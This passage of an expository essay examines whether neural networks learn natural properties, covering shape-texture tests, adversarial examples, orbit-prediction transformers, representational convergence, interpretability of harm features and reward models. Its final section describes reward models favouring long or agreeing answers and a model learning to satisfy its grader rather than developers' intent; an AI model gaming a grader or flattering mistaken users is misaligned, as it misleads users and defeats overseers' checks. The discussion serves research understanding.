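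Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. To check their effect, the researchers drew the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle over intact images. The edges alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, while a real 8-by-8 shuffle cut it to 7%. The edges explain part of the loss, but much of it comes from the scrambled shape. The safest conclusion is that this network can't classify images accurately from texture and colour alone.

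### Why preference and reliance differ

The two tests measure different things, so their results can both be correct. Suppose a network adds 3 points to the score of the class that matches an image's texture and 2 points to the class that matches its shape. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture scores 3 for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network classifies it by texture, as it does whenever the two cues conflict. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues match "cat", which scores 5. Without the texture, "cat" still scores 2 and every other class scores 0, so the network doesn't need texture to classify ordinary photographs.

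The opposite can also happen. Suppose shape gives 3 points and texture gives 2, but something hides the object's outline in 40% of ordinary photographs. On conflict images made from clear outlines, the network will always classify by shape. But removing the texture from ordinary photographs would leave it with neither cue in 40% of them.

People's results also differ between the two kinds of test. They chose the shape in 96% of the conflict images, but cutting photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces barely reduced their accuracy. Tests with conflicting cues can show which cue viewers follow, but not how much they depend on it when the cues agree, as they usually do outside the laboratory.

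The same gap could affect tests involving value terms. Testers might write polite threats and rude jokes to find out whether a system that flags "harmful" messages is responding to harm or to rudeness. The results would show which cue the system follows when the two conflict, but not what it depends on for ordinary messages, many of which are both rude and harmful.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out another problem with the original test. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape share as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 classes, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. The shape share therefore ignores the roughly three-quarters of answers that matched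 neither.

Kim and colleagues instead made separate images of pure shapes and pure textures, using classes that people easily recognise by one or the other, such as clocks by shape and brain coral by texture. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right class. On this measure, the texture share of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 0.77 to 0.49, almost exactly even. Because the shapes and textures come from different classes, the 0.49 partly reflects the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues also fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture.

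Another test casts doubt on what ResNet-50 learned from the repainted images. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both, so texture alone can't help. With nine categories, random guessing gets both right about 1% of the time.

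A standard ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right. Networks trained on repainted images had much higher shape shares in the conflict test but did little or no better on the pairs. This training seems to have reduced their reliance on texture more than it improved their ability to recognise how an object's parts fit together.

### Other images and other training

The features a network relies on also depend on what its training labels distinguish. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in much the same way on everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial images. With everyday photographs, the network relied most on local shape. With medical images, the results varied between datasets, but removing colour usually hurt performance badly, except on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. With satellite and aerial images, the network relied more on texture than it did with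 the other two kinds of image. This makes sense because a field differs from a residential area more in its repeated patterns than in its outline.

Changing a network to favour shape can make it less accurate on some tasks. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters covered a wider area, which makes it more sensitive to shape. They retrained only the last layer of each network for every new task. The shape-biased network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). A classifier of dog breeds would need texture even if texture were less natural than shape.

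Networks trained to match images with text come closest to people. CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy without local shape, the same as people. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and found that all three preferred shape. The older conflict test had detected this preference in only one of them.

Doshi and colleagues found the same trend with their rearranged pictures. SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, got 78% of the pairs right. A transformer of the same size trained only on class labels got 24%, though it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance also makes small image networks rely less on texture and more on shape.

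Language may not be the cause. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, far more than the number of images in ImageNet, and DINOv2, which learned from images without any text or labels, got 61% of Doshi and colleagues' pairs right. If language does contribute, a network could resemble people by learning the categories of those who wrote its captions, whether or not those categories are natural. The tests cover only encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers, and the chat models that contain such encoders may behave differently.

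### Patterns people cannot see

Besides shape, texture and colour, which people can see and name, networks use patterns that people can't see. These patterns make them vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case that Buckner (2020) discusses in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adding a pattern too faint for people to see made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

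Many researchers had put such errors down to accidents of the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the faint patterns really do help to predict the class. They consider a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if

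average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

A feature is robust if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) stays above zero after an adversary has altered every image, within a set limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible. For example, suppose the average is 0.6 for one feature and 0.3 for another. If the adversary can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the averages fall to 0.5 and −0.2, so only the first feature is robust, although both are useful.

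To test whether non-robust features are useful in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered a whole training set. For example, they changed a picture of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". A person would see a dog with the wrong label. They chose each picture's new class at random in one version of the training set and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". They trained a new network on each version and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

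| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, a picture's visible content is almost unrelated to its label. Under the fixed rule, it predicts the wrong label, so a network that had learned to recognise visible dogs would label every dog a cat. The new network must have learned from the faint patterns, which must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats for it to have recognised them. Gabriel Goh found that visible features are still slightly correlated with the labels in the random version, which accounts for a little of the accuracy there. Such a small correlation is unlikely to explain the result under the fixed rule, where visible features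 mostly predict the wrong label.

These patterns can be very simple for a network. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a single unit multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results, which is one of the simplest functions a network can express. Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other number by 0.01 increases the total by about 31. A person wouldn't notice the change, so a feature can be simple for a network even if people can't perceive it.

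Some adversarial examples, however, contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes them as bugs of one particular set of weights. Some non-robust features may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

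### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern that predicts the class of new photographs isn't noise, but it might not be a real property of cats and dogs either. Buckner argues that it could be an artefact, which is something the method of observation helps to produce. For example, a lens flare is useful evidence about where the light came from, but its form depends partly on the lens, and it isn't part of the scene. Similarly, in Fourier analysis, a finite sum of waves that approximates a function with a sudden jump overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot reliably marks the jump's position but gives the wrong value for the function there.

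Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. The contrasts are real, and anyone who ignored them would struggle to explain the birds' choice of mates.

Buckner therefore returns to green and grue. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people find green things similar because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. That may justify some trust in the properties people notice, but it gives no reason to think other properties would be worse for prediction. A network might start from different properties and predict just as well or better. On Lewis's view, too, how natural a property is does not depend on whether people can see it.

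Buckner suggests three ways to identify artefacts. The first is to find out which design choices produce which patterns, as engineers did when they traced the checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to a setting in the networks that made them. The second is to apply very different methods to the same data and check whether the same pattern appears. The third is to intervene on a pattern and see whether the thing it predicts changes. For example, sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest used to give Buckner visual migraines. He had them nowhere else in Germany, so they perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but treating them would not have changed the forest.

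The existing evidence bears mainly on the second approach. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different architectures. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from their relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with examples made for ResNet-50. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one design. But the networks all learned by gradient descent from similar photographs, so the patterns could still come from the cameras or the training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

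It is harder to test whether a feature is real by intervening. Editing a photograph of a cat isn't enough, because adding a faint pattern leaves the cat unchanged, and so does painting out its ears, which are certainly real. A proper test would change the animal and check whether the pattern changed with it. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the investigator's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately. And with photographs, nobody has an independent account of the real divisions among things to compare with what a network has found.

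## Tests of whether networks recover known structure in the world

Physics, unlike photographs, provides an independent account of the real divisions among things. Lewis expected physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties, and gave mass as a likely example. Researchers can therefore train a network on data that obey a known law and check whether it learns the quantities in that law. Einstein's theory of gravity has replaced Newton's, but Newton's law is exactly true in a simulation built on it.

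### A transformer trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

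A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The training data gave the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and the transformer learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that the planets don't move.

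A network that had learned only Kepler's ellipses could do equally well, so Vafa and colleagues devised a further test, the inductive bias probe. They first specify the "state", the facts that matter according to the law, which for orbits are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, train a fresh copy of the network on each, and record each copy's predictions for new inputs.

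When the output is yes or no and the number of states is finite, the probe gives two scores:

respecting state = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

Suppose inputs A and B share a state and C has a different one. If 90 of 100 copies of the network give A and B the same answer, that pair scores 0.9 for respecting state. If 60 copies give A and C the same answer and 40 give them different answers, that pair scores 0.4 for distinguishing state. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered yes would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

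The probe compares how the network extrapolates with the extrapolations that the law allows. This is similar to asking how speakers would apply "verd" to new cases after a small sample.

Orbits have infinitely many states, so here Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

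They also trained it to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula in *m*₁, *m*₂ and *r* that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three left out distance, and one was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times.

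Vafa and colleagues describe the transformer as behaving as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But one trained network made all the predictions, so the five formulas may differ only because no short formula fits those predictions. The network would still have failed to learn Newton's law, but in a more ordinary way.

The test was also harder for the transformer than for the oracle, which was given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the force on the planet, which is proportional to that mass, can't be calculated from the orbit alone. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic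 regression again gave a wrong law, *m*₁/*e*^*r*.

In a small further test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given orbits with a few of the forces filled in and had to supply the rest. Most of their answers were poor too. But the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Boards with the same legal moves

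The network's inductive bias didn't match Newton's law, which leaves open what it did match. Vafa and colleagues found a partial answer to this kind of question in the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. They trained networks on transcripts of 20 million games to predict the next move. The networks never see the state, which is the position of all the tiles. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

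On the probe, this transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The researchers split the second score to see which boards the transformer confused. It was 0.63 for pairs of different boards that allow different next moves, but 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves. All five network designs in the study showed such a gap. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct whole boards, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

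The networks tended to group boards by which next moves they allow, a property that mattered for their training task. This is a real property of boards, but two boards that share it can still be different positions to a player and under the rules. Similarly, a network that predicts which messages moderators will delete might group threats with spam, since moderators delete both.

The probe may understate what the transformer learned about the board. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the Othello-trained one on the first score and better on the second. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to report which colour had more tiles, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. The Othello-trained transformer had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even if it didn't extrapolate from small samples as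 someone who knew the board would.

### Supplying the right assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token enters the transformer as a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so the lists for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for distant ones. The network has to learn from data which positions are close together.

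The network learned the coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict them from the trained network's lists, the R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in the lists as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

In a simplified version with waves in place of orbits, the unexplained share of the variation, 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same R². But the improvement from adding data slowed markedly in larger experiments.

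Liu and colleagues instead built three assumptions into the network and its training:

- **Smoothness.** They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions were similar from the start.
- **Stability.** A network that predicts many steps ahead feeds its own errors back into its inputs, and simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.
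- **Temporal locality.** They limited the network to the two most recent positions, where a typical transformer can use a thousand or more.

The reason for choosing two positions is that Newton's law fixes a planet's acceleration, and for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line. For a planet circling at distance 1 in the researchers' units, with a time step of 0.2, the straight line misses the next position by 0.04, and the correction points towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute this correction, which is proportional to the force.

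With only smoothness and stability, the network predicted orbits well but learned something closer to Kepler's description. The table shows, as R², how well a linear formula could recover two sets of quantities from the network's internal activity.

| Positions the network could use | Force | Size and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

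The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured ellipses over forces. Ellipses are not gerrymandered, but in Lewis's terms the force law is closer to perfectly natural, because the shape of an orbit follows from the force law and not the other way round.

The network matched Newton because its designers, who already knew Newton's equation, chose to give it the two positions that the equation requires. A person's choice of encoding had similarly led the single unit to green. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* states that without such biases the correct law is "impossible to learn". One family of experiments can't establish impossibility, and even with 100 positions the network's activity carried a fair amount of information about force.

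None of the three assumptions is about gravity. Smoothness and locality hold for many physical processes, so a designer could reasonably build them in without knowing the law of gravity. The result therefore fits a moderate view that a network can find natural quantities if its design reflects some general facts about the world.

There are two reasons to be cautious about even that. A linear formula that recovers the force shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. And every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the network did not need to learn mass, which is the only property in Newton's law that Lewis lists as perfectly natural.

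### Agreement between networks

Both experiments used one narrow task, and training a network only on orbits does little to favor a law that also covers falling apples. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that broader training changes this. It hypothesizes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on the same statistical model of reality. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners would arrive at the same high-level concepts.

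Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect the representations of different networks to converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks have a simplicity bias, which Huh and colleagues think grows with size, so larger networks should settle on the same simple solutions. They add that the shared solution may be close to the truth if, as many scientists believe, the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

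That last step assumes that what is simple for a network is also simple in physics. Vafa and colleagues' transformer is a counterexample, though Huh and colleagues could reply that the transformer had only one task.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it finds the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly to the picture, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the caption. The pair's score is the fraction of the ten that the two lists share, so three matches give a score of 0.3. The overall score is the average across all pairs. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

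Language models that were better at predicting text had higher similarity scores with vision models, and these scores also rose with the ability of the vision model. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks represented images more alike. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. This is far more than chance would produce, but far fewer than the ten that identical representations would share.

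Huh and colleagues also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one text. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best such network represents *a* and *b* with a similarity of

log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

plus a constant. If two events each occur in 1% of samples, and occur together in 0.1%, they coincide ten times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is about 2.3. These frequencies are the same for events, pictures and texts, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on texts end up with the same similarities.

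The proof holds for any one-to-one coding of events, including one as arbitrary as the permutations in Putnam's argument. It shows that the networks represent the same events as occurring together, but not which properties of those events are more natural. The one-to-one assumption also fails for much of language. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture, and the same is true of many statements that use value terms.

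### How far the agreement goes

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that vision and language models agree to some degree, but have disputed how much and about what.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Representations with more dimensions match better by accident. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the score each time, and took roughly the top 5% mark of the shuffled scores as the new zero:

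corrected score = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

A score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17 if shuffled captions reach 0.4. Negative results count as zero.

The correction mattered most for measures of overall similarity, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

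In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language models agree in much detail about which items are neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model may pick a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

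The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours increased in proportion, so the models do agree about broad categories. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between images, vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that corrected scores fall as the test of agreement becomes stricter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of tests they pass, rather than by any single score.

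Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the trend Huh and colleagues reported, at least when ability is measured by exams in reasoning and general knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this departure to the noisy Wikipedia captions. With careful descriptions written by people, the correlation between agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics. The highest agreement scores between vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models with the same kind of input.

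These findings are compatible. Capable models of both kinds group cats with cats and trucks with trucks, and better language models do so more reliably, but the finer structure depends on the kind of input. The finer structure matters most for eligibility, because green and grue things, or harmful and merely offensive messages, can fall in the same broad group, and a word needs to refer to one and not the other.

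### Shared data and shared design

Networks might agree because they have found the same real divisions, because they learned from the same data, or because they have similar designs.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the influence of data by varying how much training data two networks shared while keeping everything else constant. More overlap generally made the networks more similar, as did more overlap in their tasks. Most large models learn from the same internet. Vision and language models receive different kinds of input, but people made both the photographs and the text, mostly about the same things. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports the Platonic hypothesis, acknowledges that nobody has yet fully separated the effect of shared data from that of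 a shared world.

The evidence on whether networks agree because of their design depends on how similarity is measured. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* found almost no similarity between untrained networks, so training must produce the agreement seen on its measure. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that centered kernel alignment (CKA) was higher between untrained language models than between trained ones. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), CKA depended more on the type of architecture than on which company built a model or where its data came from, while the nearest-neighbour score was inconclusive.

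Even when networks agree because of what they have learned, they may agree on the wrong features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks may agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate their activity whether or not they matter most. They also consider a more hopeful explanation, that only a few representations are efficient or learnable enough for any learner to use. "Convergence Without Understanding" found that language models represented a problem similarly before reaching a decision (CKA 0.875) but not afterwards (0.274). Huh and colleagues mention that agreement may also arise because researchers often set out to build systems that think like people.

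In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 networks that process molecules, materials or proteins, some from text codes and others from the positions of atoms. The better a network was at predicting the energy of a material, the more its representation resembled that of the best network. This is some of the strongest evidence that networks converge on something real, because energy is a physical quantity and the networks differed widely in design.

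But the same study found that accurate predictions and similar representations did not always occur together. On large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the networks predicted poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Networks resembled each other most on these molecules if they shared an architecture, whereas on materials like those in their training data, they resembled each other most if they had learned from the same dataset. One network, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate networks, although it did worse than one of those networks on a broader set of molecules.

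Edamadaka and colleagues could recognise the misleading kind of agreement by comparing each predicted energy with a value calculated from quantum mechanics. Researchers can check a prediction of a message's harmfulness only against the labels people give the message, and people disagree about those labels.

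## Measurements of evaluative features in language models

Nobody has a formula for harm like Newton's formula for force. Researchers studying language models therefore ask more narrowly which category a model uses when it treats something as harmful, good or approved, and how closely that category matches people's use of the word. The answer depends partly on how they identify a feature inside the model.

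### Probes, autoencoders and neurons

As a language model reads a message, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. The simplest way to find a feature in this activity is with a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten explains in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A probe is a direction in the space of possible activity. To build one for harm, researchers can average the activity for messages labelled harmful and subtract the average for messages labelled harmless.

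With only three numbers, the average activity might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for harmful messages and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for harmless ones, a difference of (0.6, 0, 0.3). A message's score is the sum of its activity numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding difference. The average harmful message scores 0.60 and the average harmless one 0.15. A new message with activity (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.51, which is closer to the harmful average.

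A probe is limited by the quality of its labels. One trained to detect harmful messages may instead detect rudeness if most of the messages labelled harmful are rude. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. An autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them:

activity ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

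Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and give it a name, such as "threats".

The third option is to study the model's own neurons, the units in the middle of each transformer block. This requires no extra training.

### Whether the list of features is unique

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical list of a model's features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that don't divide into smaller ones. If a model had such a list, researchers could look up whether "harmful" was on it.

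"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some features copied from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one reduced the smaller one's error because they added information it had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated information it already had.

The larger lists had a different fault, in that many of their directions combined simpler ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second autoencoder on the directions the first had found. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

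The penalty for using many features helps to explain this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. An autoencoder with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. The penalty therefore favours the nine combined features, although the six are more basic. In the same way, a small autoencoder might have one feature for harm in general, while a larger one has separate features for threats, fraud and dangerous medical advice. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and are unsure whether a canonical list of features exists.

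Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most of this evidence was misread. That neuron responds to a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share, and it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames.

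Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and weaker tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

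Other results support the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

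The number of functions a neuron has still depends on whether one counts by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, classify neurons by what they add to the model's output. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if classified by its inputs, but only one if classified by its output. By their standard, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

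Cammarata grants that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak a response still counts. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, in IBTimes UK, reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard is too loose. The standard matters for value terms because someone who finds a neuron that responds to insults, threats and bad reviews could say that it detects three things or only one, hostility.

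Neurons have one advantage over autoencoder features, since the network itself fixes them and no researcher has to choose how many to extract. But engineers choose how many neurons the network has. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons responded to specific cars. If neurons represent harm as they represent cars, a small language model might have a neuron for harm in general and a large one might have only neurons for particular harms. Lewis's ranking of properties could not change with the size of a network.

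Larger models also spread each prediction over more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons a model must keep at each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, that number rose about twentyfold, though the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

### Neurons that respond to harm

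Some neurons have very specific evaluative roles. Cammarata, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, describes one that tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata also reports that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common. On this view, a broad word like "deception" is a useful starting point for a search, but the model probably builds deceptive behaviour from finer parts that have no everyday names.

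Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how well neurons detect harmful text. They selected neurons by reading descriptions of what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Adding a neuron's output to the model's activity changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did, so the model can use the signals it carries.

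The result suggests that a model trained to predict text distinguishes something close to harm before anyone supplies examples of it. The remaining gap may arise because the neurons track a different category from the labellers', or because they track the same category with more noise. Shone and Dunlap also chose the neurons by their descriptions, so their selection already relied on the ordinary concept of harm.

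### Length, agreement and approval

Developers usually teach a language model what people approve of in two steps. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly. In the standard formula,

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

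Suppose raters care about accuracy but also tend to like long answers, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every 100 words. A correct answer of 100 words scores 1.5, and a wrong answer of 400 words scores 2. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer the wrong answer 62% of the time. If it also gives more than 1 point for agreeing with the user, an answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores higher than an equally long answer that corrects them.

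Length and agreement are familiar shortcuts in reward models. A reward model that uses them may still predict raters' preferences correctly. If it does, the mismatch is between what raters prefer and what makes an answer good, and predicting their preferences more accurately would not remove it.

Length and agreement are properties of the answer, but a language model can also learn to respond to the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves exactly like one that does what the developers intended, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds before *t*.

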